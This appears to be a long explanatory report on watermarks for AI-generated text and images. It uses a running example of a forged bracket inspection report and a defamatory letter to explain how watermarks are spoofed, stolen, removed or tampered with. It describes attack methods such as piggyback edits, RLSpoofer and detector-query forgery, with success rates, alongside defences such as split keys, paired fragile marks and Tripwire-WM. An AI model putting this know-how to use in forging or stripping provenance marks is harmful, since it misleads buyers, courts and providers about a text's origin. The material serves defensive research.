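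The objection is sound against the method Gruber describes, which uses green and red lists. In the version that Milis and colleagues tested, the watermark multiplies the odds of a green word against a red one by e², or about 7.4. Suppose the model gives the best word a probability of 80 percent and the second best 20 percent. If the best word is red and the second best is green, the watermark raises the second-best word's probability to 65 percent.

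Claude's method doesn't shift the odds in this way. Averaged over all possible keys, it still picks the second most probable word 20 percent of the time, the same as without a watermark. Someone who wants the most probable word at every step is objecting to the random draw rather than the watermark. Nearly all chatbots use a random draw because always taking the most probable word makes their answers repetitive.

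Google DeepMind also tested SynthID-Text on real users. According to Anthropic's summary, it watermarked some of Gemini's answers, compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of unmarked answers, and found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports the same result from its own internal tests, and Mistral found no significant difference with its watermark.

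Few readers would give an answer a thumbs-down because a model wrote "jumped" instead of "leaped", so the ratings alone can't rule out the small losses in prose quality that worry Gruber. Together, the ratings and the mathematics make it unlikely that Claude's watermark noticeably harms an individual answer, but neither bears on Gruber's complaint that users get nothing in return.

The more realistic drawback is a loss of variety. With a single key, Aaronson's rule always makes the same choice after the same words, so a model given the same prompt twice gives the same answer twice. A recurring phrase could also force the same continuation each time within one answer. SynthID-Text avoids this by returning to an ordinary random draw when the preceding words repeat. TextSeal switches between two keys, and Mistral picks a hidden set of keys at random for each request. Using more than one key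 makes the answers more varied, but whoever tests the text no longer knows which key applied. That probably explains why Aaronson's scheme lost more marks with two keys than with one.

OpenAI's textGrain limits how far the key can decide the next word. It uses the key to divide the vocabulary into groups and to favour some of them, then draws a word from the winning group according to the model's own probabilities. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out what this costs. They consider a text of n tokens in which the share of tokens that still carry the mark after editing is about n^(−a), and the probability that the model departs from its favourite word is about n^(−b). As n grows, detection is possible under these conditions:

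textGrain: a + b < 1/2

Aaronson's scheme: 2a + b < 1

For an unedited text, a is 0. If the text is 10,000 tokens long, textGrain works only if the model chooses a word other than the most likely one more than roughly once in 100 tokens, while Aaronson's scheme could in theory work with roughly one such choice in 10,000. That advantage requires a more elaborate test than the simple sum S, which does no better than textGrain's test. If the model has plenty of choice throughout the text, b is 0 and the two conditions are the same, so the difference matters mainly for predictable writing such as contracts.

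The companies' own comparisons don't settle which watermark is best. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that OpenAI published no figures for the comparison. Mistral says it detected its watermark in 91 to 95 percent of marked 256-token answers, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. It says this was better than both textGrain and SynthID-Text at a similar loss of variety.

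## Judging whether a text watermark was forged

Suppose a university tests the engineer's inspection report and finds Claude's watermark. According to the report, the engineer counted 20 crates of 500 brackets each, exactly enough for the buyer's order. When the buyer calls, the engineer remembers counting 10 crates, having Claude write up the notes and emailing the result to X's sales manager. Somebody may have changed the 10 to a 20 afterwards. The university's result is as consistent with that change as with an honest count of 20.

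Suppose also that an anonymous letter online claims that X's brackets collapsed and killed a worker. The letter tests positive for the watermark too, and X blames Anthropic. Anthropic suspects that someone wrote the letter without Claude and imitated the watermark.

The secret key doesn't rule out either kind of fraud. It stops outsiders from calculating the watermark, but they can reuse or study the piece of it in every marked text. Anyone who wants Claude's watermark on a harmless text can ask Claude to write or translate it, so forgery is mainly useful for texts that Claude would refuse to write.

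### Changing a few words under a genuine watermark

Researchers call the trick with the crates piggyback spoofing. The forger needs one marked text and a text editor, but no knowledge of the watermark.

A forger can change many words in a text marked with Aaronson's scheme, and it should still pass detection. An 800-token report in which half the tokens were chosen from two equally likely options has an expected score of 1,000, or 0.25 points per token more than unmarked text. If each token's score depends on the four tokens before it, changing one token disturbs five scores and lowers the expected total by about 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 points. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent requires a score of about 867, so the forger could change roughly 100 well-separated words before the expected score fell that low.

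Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, measured how often a lower score reveals such edits. They took texts with one of four existing watermarks and either replaced 5 or 10 percent of the tokens at random or had a language model reverse the sentiment within a word limit. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of intact texts, none of the four watermarks detected more than 23.1 percent of the edited ones. SynthID-Text, the method on which Claude's watermark is based, detected at most 13 percent.

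The watermarks that depended least on the exact wording did worst. One derives its pattern from the meaning of the preceding text to survive paraphrasing, and it exposed none of the random replacements. This weakness is hard to avoid with a single watermark, because providers want the mark to survive a corrected typo, and a mark that does will also survive a changed number of crates. The buyer should therefore ask the engineer for the version that went to X.

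### Learning the pattern from marked texts

Someone who wants to put the watermark on an entirely new text has to learn which words the key makes more likely. With green and red lists, they can do this by comparing word frequencies in marked and ordinary texts. If the key puts "brackets" on the green list after "steel", marked texts will contain "steel brackets" more often than ordinary texts do.

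A forger can also learn a watermark like Claude's, because with only one key or a few, it keeps favouring the same candidates for the next word after the same preceding words. The forger has to see those preceding words several times to notice the pattern, so the watermark is harder to learn when it depends on more of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possibilities for one preceding token but 125 trillion for a sequence of three, and most of those sequences never recur.

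In 2024, Nikola Jovanović and two colleagues showed that this kind of learning, which they called watermark stealing, worked in practice against green and red lists. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) repeated the attack with 30,000 marked texts of 800 tokens each. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar attack with 10,000 texts.

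Later methods train a model instead of counting words. In *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025), the forger trains a small model on a marked model's answers, and the small model picks up the watermark along with the content. The forger doesn't need to know how the watermark works or see the marked model's probabilities.

Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used far less data in *RLSpoofer*, training a small model to rewrite texts with only 100 pairs, each an unmarked text and a marked model's rewrite of it. Training took about an hour and a half on four workstation graphics processors, which would probably cost tens of dollars at most to rent.

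*MarkSec* includes a method called De-Mark, in which the forger also needs to see the probabilities the marked model assigns to candidate words. A provider can choose not to reveal them.

| Method | What the forger had | Watermarks tested | Forgeries that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting words (2024) | Typically 10,000 to 30,000 marked texts | Green and red lists | 0 to 1% in *MarkSec*, up to 87% in tests by Aremu and colleagues |
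| DITTO | 10,000 pairs of texts | Six schemes | 0.25 to 56% |
| RLSpoofer | 100 pairs of texts | The same six schemes | 29 to 62% |
| De-Mark | Marked texts and the model's probabilities | One green-and-red-list scheme, four settings | 98 to 100%, or 47 to 64% if the text also had to be of acceptable quality |

The figures for DITTO and RLSpoofer come from Huang and colleagues, who counted a forgery as successful only if it roughly kept the meaning of the original text. Without that condition, DITTO's best result against one of the schemes rises from 56 to 94.3 percent, because it often imitated the watermark well but lost the original meaning.

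The two results for counting words are too far apart for either to be a reliable general estimate. One reason is probably that the watermarks differed in strength. Aremu and colleagues multiplied the odds of a green word by e⁴, or about 55, while *MarkSec* used e², or about 7.4. A stronger bias makes a watermark easier to detect but also easier for a forger to learn. *MarkSec* also tested only 100 forgeries for each setting.

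RLSpoofer is the most worrying of these methods for a provider. Its 100 marked rewrites contain about 50,000 tokens, 1/480 of what Gloaguen and colleagues collected, so a provider could hardly tell the forger from an ordinary customer. Two of the six schemes leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average, as Claude's does, and RLSpoofer still succeeded in 29 to 62 percent of attempts against them. Its results are erratic, though. Against one of these two schemes, increasing the number of pairs from 100 to 200 lowered the success rate from 60.8 to 25.3 percent. The six schemes also didn't include Aaronson's or SynthID-Text, so the table is not an estimate for Claude.

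Milis and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they tried the counting method on TextSeal, Meta's variant of Aaronson's scheme, which is closer to the schemes in commercial use. The forger could put the watermark on most texts when each token's score depended on the two preceding tokens, but on at most 3 percent when it depended on three. According to Raschka, Claude's watermark uses four. That should make counting harder still, although it may not stop a method like RLSpoofer.

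A longer context makes a watermark harder to forge but easier to remove. After random changes to a quarter of the tokens, about 56 percent keep their original score with a one-token context (0.75²), compared with the 24 percent calculated earlier for a four-token context.

### What a public detector would give away

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their text detectors partly because a forger could use one to check and improve a forgery. In October 2026, Milis and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of how much detector access helps a forger.

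They took 1,000 answers that people had written to questions online, averaging 220 tokens, and tried to make them pass as watermarked. In one attack, a small language model rephrased the whole answer. In the other, the attacker changed 10 percent of the words. The detector had a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and the attacker had one of four levels of access:

- no detector at all
- a detector that answers only yes or no
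- a detector that also gives a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high
- a detector that reveals the score of every token

The table shows the more successful of the two attacks in each case.

| Watermark | No detector | Yes or no | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's scheme, one key | 0.2% | 0.6% | 56.3% |
| Aaronson's scheme, two keys | 0.1% | 0.3% | 48.3% |
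| Green and red lists, one key | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Green and red lists, two keys | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38.8% |

A detector that highlights suspicious words would help teachers and editors, but it would also show a forger which words to replace. A detector that returns p-values is nearly as dangerous, because a forger can compare two of them to estimate how much a single word contributes. This attack takes at least twice as many queries.

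If a detector answers only yes or no, a forger has to rely on luck, but repeated attempts improve the odds. If 1 in 1,000 unmarked texts passes by chance, a forger who submits 1,000 sufficiently different versions has about a 63 percent chance that at least one passes. A provider that opens its detector to the public should therefore limit the number of queries. Milis and colleagues also suggest answering at random when a score is close to the threshold.

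Forging a watermark by swapping words can introduce visible errors. In one example, "different ways to resize a ring" became "different ways that resize a ring". An odd word choice doesn't prove forgery, because people make the same mistakes.

### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise for watermarks that switch between two keys at random, as TextSeal does. The provider publishes a detector for only one of the keys, so anyone can test a text for that half of the watermark, while the provider tests for both halves.

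For example, if half of the tokens in the 800-token report offer two equally likely words and the false positive rate is 0.1 percent, the report needs a public score of about 890 to pass the public detector and an average score of about 863 to pass the provider's own test.

| Text | Public score | Private score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Genuinely marked | 900 | 900 | 900 |
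| Forged until it just passes the public detector | 895 | 800 | 848 |
| Forged more heavily | 980 | 800 | 890 |

The forger sees only the public score, so only that score rises. The lightly forged text passes the public detector but fails the provider's test. The heavily forged text passes both, but its public score exceeds its private score by 180. In unmarked text, a gap of about 125 or more in that direction would occur by chance about one time in 1,000.

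The gap in marked text doesn't follow such a simple distribution, so the provider needs another way to judge it. Its software swaps the public and private scores for a random selection of tokens, then recalculates the total gap, repeating this 50,000 times. If the keys played equal roles when the text was written, the real gap should look like one of the shuffled ones. If fewer than 1 in 1,000 shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, the provider reports tampering. A public score that is unusually low relative to the private score suggests that someone used the public detector to remove the watermark.

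The researchers tested this on TextSeal, giving the forger the token scores for the public key. When the forger changed up to 20 percent of the words, 99.3 percent of the forgeries passed the public detector, but only 18.8 percent passed both of the provider's tests. When the forger changed up to 40 percent, almost none passed both tests, because the gap became too obvious.

A forger who knows about the second test can do better by stopping after the average score has risen far enough but before the gap looks suspicious. Up to 44.7 percent of these forgeries passed both tests. The shuffling test can miss them because a few very high-scoring words account for most of the gap, and those words also produce large gaps in some of the shuffles.

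Careful forgers need token scores or p-values to be this precise, so the split key looks much safer than these percentages suggest if the detector gives only yes-or-no answers. The buyer would get a free test, and the provider would keep a second one for disputes.

The provider must still be cautious about accusing a customer of forgery. The tampering test wrongly reported about ten of 5,992 genuine, unaltered texts (0.17 percent) as forged.

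The split also doesn't help against every forgery. Someone who learns the pattern from marked texts without using the public detector learns both halves equally, so there is no gap between them. Changing 10 crates to 20 also disturbs both halves equally, so both the public detector and the provider's tests would still attribute the altered report to Claude.

### Looking for traces of a learned pattern

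A forger who has learned a watermark from samples knows it only in part. The forger can reliably pick green words, the ones the watermark favors, after phrases that appeared often in the samples, but has to guess after rare phrases. The provider's software uses the key, so it marks text equally well after both. Gloaguen and colleagues use this difference to tell forged texts from genuine ones.

The test measures the correlation between how common a word sequence is in ordinary text and whether its last word is green. A correlation alone doesn't prove forgery, because predictable phrases can produce one in genuine text too. The provider therefore has its own model write a continuation from the first 25 tokens of the suspect text, then compares the correlation in that continuation with the one in the suspect text.

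The researchers tried this test on forgeries made by counting words and by training a model on marked texts. They set it to wrongly flag 1 percent of genuine texts as forged.

| Length of the suspect text | Forgeries found, counting words | Forgeries found, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 16 to 62% | 48 to 57% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37 to 93% | 86 to 91% |
| 2,000 tokens | 73 to 100% | 100% |
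| 3,000 tokens | 91 to 100% | 100% |

If the letter about X's brackets is 500 tokens long, the test could easily miss a forgery. Anthropic would have a better chance of detecting one if it had several letters from the same sender and joined them into one long text. It would have to be sure that the letters came from one source, since adding genuine Claude texts would dilute the evidence.

This test doesn't require the provider to change its watermark in advance, and it caused no more false alarms than expected on genuine texts that people had edited. But it has no guaranteed success rate, and Gloaguen and colleagues expect that a forger who learns the word lists more cleverly could avoid leaving such traces. Their experiments came before RLSpoofer, so they don't show whether the test would catch its forgeries. The test also can't detect forgeries made with a stolen key, because the thief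 can mark rare phrases as reliably as the provider.

### Using several keys at random

Aremu and colleagues make a provider's answers less useful to a forger by having the provider keep several keys and pick one at random for each answer. A genuine answer should then match exactly one key. A forger who collects many answers without knowing which key marked each one will learn a mixture of the marks, and text forged from that mixture tends to match two or more keys.

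With four keys, the success rate for harmful texts fell from as much as 87 percent to as little as 1 percent. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. If there are r keys and a forged text matches each of them independently with probability p, the probability that it matches exactly one is

r · p · (1 − p)^(r−1) ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r−1)

The bound is 50 percent for two keys and 42 percent for four, and it never falls below about 37 percent, however many keys the provider adds. It holds no matter how many samples the forger collects, but only if the forger can't sort them by key and the matches are independent. The researchers point out that it is not a cryptographic guarantee.

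The rule could also make honest text look forged. With four keys and an overall false positive rate of 1 percent, a genuine answer has about a 0.75 percent chance of matching one of the three wrong keys. The risk is greater if the engineer pastes two long answers from the model into one report, because there is a 75 percent chance that they carry different keys. If they do, a provider that applied the rule strictly would call the honest report a forgery.

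As with the split key, changing the number of crates has no effect on this test. The altered report still matches exactly one key.

### Pairing a robust mark with a fragile one

To catch small edits, Feng and colleagues put two watermarks into the same words. The first depends on only one preceding token and survives most edits. The second depends on the entire preceding text, so changing one word destroys it from that point on. The detector compares the two results:

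- If it finds both watermarks, the text is intact.
- If it finds only the robust one, the text came from the model, but someone has changed it.
- If it doesn't find the robust one, it reports no watermark.

If someone changes the number of crates in the middle of the inspection report, the second half loses its fragile watermark, but the robust one stays almost intact. The detector can then show that the model wrote most of the text but not this exact version, which would be impossible with a single watermark.

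In tests on two small language models, the pair detected between 89.5 and 100 percent of altered texts, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The watermark doesn't react to changes that readers can't see, such as extra spaces or lookalike letters from another alphabet. When the researchers swapped 30 percent of eligible letters for lookalikes, only 1 percent of the texts triggered a false alarm.

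The two watermarks must share the limited freedom a model has in choosing words. In one setting, giving the robust watermark four fifths of that freedom, instead of half, raised its detection rate after paraphrasing from 82 to 92.4 percent but slightly lowered the share of sentiment reversals that the pair detected, from 99.4 to 97.2 percent.

The position of the edit matters more. A change near the end of a text damages only the last few tokens of the fragile watermark, so the detector may miss it. A fraudster who replaced the bank account number in the last line of the bracket contract would have a good chance of going undetected. Feng and colleagues suggest testing the final passages separately but leave this for later work.

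The buyer also can't use the fragile watermark to tell a fraudulent edit from a harmless one. Correcting a typo early in the report would break the watermark as thoroughly as changing the number of crates. The buyer would learn only that somebody had changed the report, and would have to compare it with the engineer's copy to find out what was different.

### Putting a signature into the wording

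In principle, an attacker could learn the secrets behind any of the watermarks described so far by studying watermarked texts. A digital signature doesn't have this problem, because nobody can work out the private key from signed documents. Some researchers have therefore tried to hide a signature in the words themselves, where it would survive copying and pasting.

1. The model writes an opening passage in the normal way.
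2. The provider's software signs this passage with a private key.
3. As the model continues, the software steers its choice of words so that they spell out the signature. Where "big" and "large" would be equally suitable, for instance, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1.
4. Anyone with the public key can read the signature from the later words and check it against the opening passage.

The detector can therefore be public, and the buyer could check the inspection report without asking Anthropic or a university.

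One difficulty is that a short letter has no room for a digital signature in its word choices. Ed25519, a common modern method, produces a 512-bit signature. If half of all tokens offer a choice between two equally likely words and each choice carries one bit, the signature takes up 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words.

Signatures are also fragile, because changing one letter in the signed passage invalidates them. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues developed a publicly detectable watermark of this type, and *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) notes that it tolerates no change in the signed block. According to Milis and colleagues, the detector works only if a continuous stretch of the text survives. Later work by Fairoze and others found that a watermark could in principle be robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable at once, but that building one was impractical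 with existing ways of embedding information.

Feng and colleagues tested Bileve, an earlier scheme that signs the first 44 tokens and hides the signature in the following 512. Verification failed for 91.1 percent of texts, even though nobody had edited them. The detector receives ordinary text and has to divide it into tokens again, often differently from the model. When the researchers supplied the original tokens, every text passed. The scheme also made the writing far less natural by a standard measure, and it doesn't protect the 512 tokens that carry the signature. If the number of crates came after the first 44 tokens, someone could change it without altering anything the provider had signed.

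Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, replace the ordinary signature with one that also accepts texts close to the signed one. This requires a less strict definition of forgery. Under the definition given earlier, any text that passes but did not come from the model is a forgery. Under theirs, it must also be far from everything the model wrote:

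Pr[ Detect(x) = 1 and dist(x, y) > d for every y in Q ] ≤ negl(λ)

Here x is the attacker's text, Q contains the model's outputs, dist counts the positions at which two texts differ, and d is the largest difference the scheme tolerates. An attacker without the private key has practically no chance of putting the watermark on an unrelated text, such as the letter about X's brackets.

The report with 20 crates instead of 10 still passes, because it differs from the original in only one place. The scheme addresses this with a second property, called recoverability, which means that whenever the detector finds a watermark, it also identifies the text that the tested one was derived from. The buyer could then see that the original said 10.

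These properties are proved only for substitutions. Changing "10" to "20" leaves every other character in place, but inserting "not" near the beginning shifts all the characters after it, so a position-by-position comparison finds differences almost everywhere. The guarantee that the watermark survives editing does not cover insertions or deletions, although both are a normal part of editing.

Lin and colleagues' proof also depends on an ordinary signature scheme that nobody can forge, and on a way of hiding the signature that survives the same substitutions as the signature. Their scheme also uses a hash that reveals whether two texts are close to each other. As with any signature, the private key must remain secret. Like other text watermarks, the scheme needs a model with enough freedom in its choice of words.

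In October 2026, Milis and colleagues concluded that no cryptographic method was yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. For now, the engineer would be better off attaching an ordinary digital signature to the PDF. The signature would be lost if someone copied the text into an email, but it would expose the change to the number of crates.

### What an accused provider can check

Suppose Anthropic wants to find out whether Claude wrote the letter about the collapsed brackets. It can investigate in several ways, but some work only if it prepared for them when it designed the watermark.

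1. It can repeat the test on the complete letter and calculate how often unmarked text would score as high. It should also ask how many texts the accuser tested. Someone who runs 10,000 unmarked letters through a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent will get about ten positive results.
2. It can search any stored answers for a similar text. If Claude once wrote a letter praising X's brackets in almost the same words, a comparison will show what somebody changed. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the provider may have deleted the answer, or a customer may have used the model through another company's cloud service.
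3. It can look for traces of a learned pattern, preferably in several letters from the same sender. For a single letter of 500 tokens, a negative result would mean little.
4. If it uses split keys, several random keys or a fragile second watermark, it can check for an imbalance, for more than one matching key or for damage to the fragile mark. It can't add any of these to a letter that already exists.
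5. It can search the detector's records for an account that submitted many slightly different versions of the letter. An honest fact-checker would rarely need to do that, while a forger with access to the detector might.
6. It can investigate whether anyone has copied the secret key. If so, statistical tests will not distinguish the thief's texts from Claude's.

Only the second check could show exactly what someone changed in a genuine answer, so how long a provider keeps its outputs affects how well it can defend itself. Keeping every conversation for this purpose would seriously intrude on users' privacy, and most users will never be involved in a dispute over a forged letter.

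If the checks find nothing, Anthropic can't prove that the letter is a forgery. X can't prove from the watermark alone that the letter is genuine, because a few changed words could have turned a harmless letter into a libel. Even a customer's ID in the watermark would not settle the matter, because a forger could use it to incriminate a particular person, as Gloaguen and colleagues warn. X should therefore focus more on finding out who posted the letter than on arguing about which program chose the words.

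## Judging a watermark in an image or a scanned page

The buyer still has no proof that the brackets exist, so X's sales manager sends a photograph of stacked crates and a scan of the stamped contract. Both arrive through a chat app as ordinary JPEG files, stripped of any signed metadata they once had. If an AI model made or altered either image, a watermark in the pixels may be the only trace left.

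### Marking the pixels or the starting noise

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture matching the user's request remains. A company can add a watermark by slightly changing the pixels after the model has finished, or by using a secret key to choose the starting noise.

To mark pixels, engineers usually train two neural networks together, an encoder that adds the mark and a detector that looks for it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, Google's account of its own image watermark, describe the training goal as minimising the average of

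ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f is the encoder, and τ is a random everyday change such as cropping or compression. The detector g should output +1 for marked pictures and −1 for unmarked ones, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong output. The distance d measures how different the marked picture looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε makes the mark sturdier but more noticeable. The trained encoder largely takes the place of a secret key, because anyone with a copy can use it to mark pictures.

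*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) explains how a watermark can be placed in the noise from which a model generates a picture. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model widely used in research, the noise for one picture is a list of 16,384 numbers, about half of them negative. A scheme called Gaussian Shading uses an encrypted message to decide the sign of each number. Another, Tree-Ring, hides a pattern of rings in the noise. The mark then affects what the objects in the picture look like and where they stand, instead of lying over the picture as a faint pattern. To find the mark, the detector runs the model backwards from the finished picture to estimate the starting noise.

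A watermark in the noise from which a model generates an image need not reduce the picture's quality, but checking it is slow, and each model needs its own version. For SynthID, Google chose to mark pixels instead, so that one system could cover all its models, including future ones. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SynthID as a mark added during generation, but SynthID's developers say they add it afterwards.

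### How a detector decides

Many image watermarks hide a message made of bits. From an unmarked picture, a detector reads more or less random bits, about half of which match the message by chance. Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *WMCopier*, give the example of a 40-bit message and a detector that accepts any picture with at least 26 matches. If the bits were fair coin tosses, about 4 percent of unmarked pictures would pass. To bring that below one in a million, the detector would have to require at least 35 matches.

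Gowal and colleagues warn that real bits don't behave like fair coin tosses. Their method compares a picture's score with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If Google used 999 unmarked pictures and none scored as high as the photograph of the crates, p would be 1 in 1,000. It couldn't be lower, however high the photograph scored, so reaching one in a million by this method takes about a million unmarked pictures. The detector can also compare the photograph's score with those of marked pictures, and give no verdict when the result is inconclusive.

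### What a SynthID result means

By October 2025, Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames, according to Gowal and colleagues. Only trusted testers could use the verification service then, but in November Google added a public check to its Gemini app. Other companies can use SynthID through partnerships, and Nvidia, for example, announced in 2025 that it would mark videos from its Cosmos models. The partner version can store 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image, enough to tell many models and customers apart.

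If the check finds SynthID in the photograph of the crates, an AI tool from Google or a partner probably generated or edited it. As with Content Credentials, the crates may still be real, so the buyer should ask for any earlier version of the photograph.

If the check finds nothing, the picture may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or the mark may have been lost. Google tested its partner version of SynthID against 30 kinds of everyday change and found that, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it missed fewer marked pictures than the published rivals. *Beyond Generation* (2026) relays a finding that even basic alterations can weaken SynthID's signal, but gives no figures.

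A deliberate attempt to remove a mark can damage it more than ordinary handling does. After Souček and colleagues tried to remove four published pixel marks, the detectors read between 49 and 82 percent of the hidden bits correctly, where random guessing would get 50 percent. The mark that survived best, CIN, is also one of the most visible.

### What a forger needs

A competitor of X might want to put an AI company's watermark on a real photograph of X's warehouse so that the buyer dismisses the photograph as AI-generated. Three research teams tested how well such forgeries work, each assuming the forger had different resources.

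| What the forger had | Watermark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One marked image (Souček and colleagues) | Four published pixel marks | 61 to 100% of the hidden bits correct |
| One marked image and a public diffusion model (Müller and colleagues) | Gaussian Shading | 95 to 100% of forgeries passed |
| One marked image and a public diffusion model (Müller and colleagues) | Tree-Ring | 23 to 100% of forgeries passed |
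| 5,000 marked images (Dong and colleagues) | Four published marks | 97% of forgeries passed on average |
| 5,000 marked images (Dong and colleagues) | Amazon's deployed mark | 99 to 100% of forgeries passed |

Souček and colleagues forged watermarks that reproduced every bit of CIN's message, 83 percent of the bits for MBRS and Video Seal, and 61 percent for TrustMark. A TrustMark message has 100 bits. If the bits read from an unmarked picture behaved like coin tosses, at least 61 would match about 1.8 percent of the time. A detector with a false positive rate of one in a million would require at least 74 matches, so it would reject the typical TrustMark forgery. An MBRS message has 256 bits, and a forgery with 83 percent of them correct would easily pass at the same false positive rate.

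TrustMark probably resisted forgery because its encoder and detector both use the picture's content. Video Seal also adapts its mark to the picture, but its detector mostly ignores the picture and accepts a mark taken from another one. The researchers trained their forgery tool for 60 hours on eight graphics processors. They published the code, and a trained copy works on new watermarks without further training, so later forgers may need much less time.

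Müller and colleagues used a public model to forge watermarks from four other image models. FLUX.1, the newest of the four, was the hardest to imitate, but 95 percent of its forged Gaussian Shading watermarks still passed, compared with 23 percent for Tree-Ring. The Gaussian Shading detector had a false positive rate of one in a million. Out of 100,000 possible customers, it attributed the forgeries that passed to the innocent customer whose picture the forger had copied.

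These forgeries changed the picture more than the other two methods did, with over ten times the squared pixel error. Small text and faces were damaged most, although the researchers could protect chosen areas. A forged mark on a scanned contract might leave visible damage around the letters, but a page without such damage could still carry a forged mark.

Having more marked pictures doesn't always help an attacker. *SemBind* (2026) notes that averaging many of them rarely works against marks in the starting noise, because the pattern differs from picture to picture. Müller and colleagues found that averaging 5,000 pictures never worked against Gaussian Shading. But Tree-Ring repeats its rings from picture to picture, and averaging forged its mark in 90 to 100 percent of cases.

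Of the three teams, only Dong and colleagues tested a commercial system, the watermark on Amazon's Titan image generator. Amazon's detector accepted nearly all the forgeries, usually with its highest confidence rating. The team reported this to Amazon and worked with it on possible defences, so the current version may be harder to forge.

Dong and colleagues tested forgeries of the four published marks with a lenient detector that would also accept 5 percent of unmarked pictures. But the forgeries reproduced about 95 percent of the bits on average, so many would probably pass a stricter detector. The method also assumes that the provider doesn't change its watermark while the forger collects pictures. Souček and colleagues point out that thousands of pictures with the same hidden message may be hard to find if the message depends on the date or the user.

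None of these experiments tested SynthID. Gowal and colleagues say they train it so that a mark taken from one picture is unlikely to work on another, the property that seems to have protected TrustMark. They also suggest storing a fingerprint, a short numerical description of the content, for every generated picture. A forged picture would then need both a valid mark and a matching fingerprint. This takes a large database, and the provider may have to delete old entries, which would leave those pictures without a fingerprint to match.

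### Recording what the picture showed

Tripwire-WM, a system for marks in the starting noise, puts the description inside the watermark instead (Wang, Sun and colleagues, *Reject and Report*, 2026). If a forger copies the mark from a generated picture of a cat onto the photograph of X's crates, the mark still contains a description of a cat, so the detector can recognise the forgery and report it to the provider.

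The underlying watermark determines only whether each number in the noise is positive or negative, which leaves the sizes of the numbers free to store a 128-bit summary of the picture. To write a 0, the software leaves a size alone. To write a 1, it replaces the size a with

Flip(a) = F⁻¹(1 − F(a))

F(a) is the share of sizes in ordinary noise that are smaller than a. Flipping swaps small and large sizes. For example, 0.13, which is larger than only 10 percent of sizes, becomes 1.64, which is larger than 90 percent. A secret random mask decides which bits the software writes as 0 and which as 1, so the sizes as a whole have the same distribution as in ordinary noise. An error-correcting code spreads the summary over all 16,384 numbers so that the detector can recover it from an imperfect estimate.

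The software needs a summary of the picture before the picture exists. It therefore generates a draft, summarises that, and then generates the final picture from noise containing the summary. The detector gives one of four answers:

| Answer | What the detector found |
|---|---|
| Watermarked | A mark and a summary that fits the picture |
| Forged | A mark with a summary of something else, or signs that someone replaced the summary |
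| Unverified | A mark, but no readable summary, usually after heavy processing |
| Unwatermarked | No mark |

Wang and colleagues prove that nobody without the key can efficiently tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, provided the underlying watermark and random number generator are secure. They estimate that the detector misreads fewer than one summary in two million. They have no proof that it will catch every forgery and rely on experiments for that, so the mathematical guarantee is narrower than the paper's title might suggest.

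In those experiments, the forger had one marked picture and, in the hardest case, the provider's own image model. Without protection, the detector accepted 98 to 100 percent of the marks copied onto real photographs. With Tripwire-WM, it accepted none and reported 98 to 100 percent as forged. Each figure comes from only 100 forgeries.

Forgers did better when they used the copied noise to generate a new picture. On everyday subjects, at most 1.8 percent of these forgeries passed as genuine. On a second set of image requests that were less like the ones used to train the summarising network, 10 to 13.4 percent passed. Without protection, 92 to 97 percent passed across the two sets. The detector reported at most 1 percent of genuine pictures as forged, even after blurring or compression.

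The protection against forgery assumes that the forger doesn't have the watermark key or the network that writes the summaries, and can't query the detector. If the network leaked, up to 82.6 percent of forgeries could pass. An additional check stopped all of these forgeries, but the researchers haven't tested it against a forger who knows about it. A public version of the detector would have to limit queries, as with text watermarks.

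The draft increased the time to generate a picture from 3.0 seconds to 6.0. Checking a picture took about 20 seconds, nearly all of it spent running the model backwards, which is necessary to check for any mark in the starting noise.

The summary is also too coarse to distinguish one dog from another, though it can distinguish a dog from a cat. It would almost certainly not distinguish a contract for 4 euros from the same contract for 3 euros, so Tripwire-WM is little use against someone who changes a number on a generated page.

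### Why random keys don't stop a single-image forgery

Choosing a key at random for each picture seems to work about as well. Aremu and colleagues, who proposed this defence for text, also tried it on Tree-Ring images, where using four keys cut the success rate for forgeries from 100 percent to 2 percent.

That figure applies only to a forger who averages many marked pictures and so mixes the keys, as with text. Forgeries passed less often when the forger collected more pictures, falling from 45 percent with 5 pictures to 2 percent with 200 or more, presumably because a small sample often contains more of one key than of the others.

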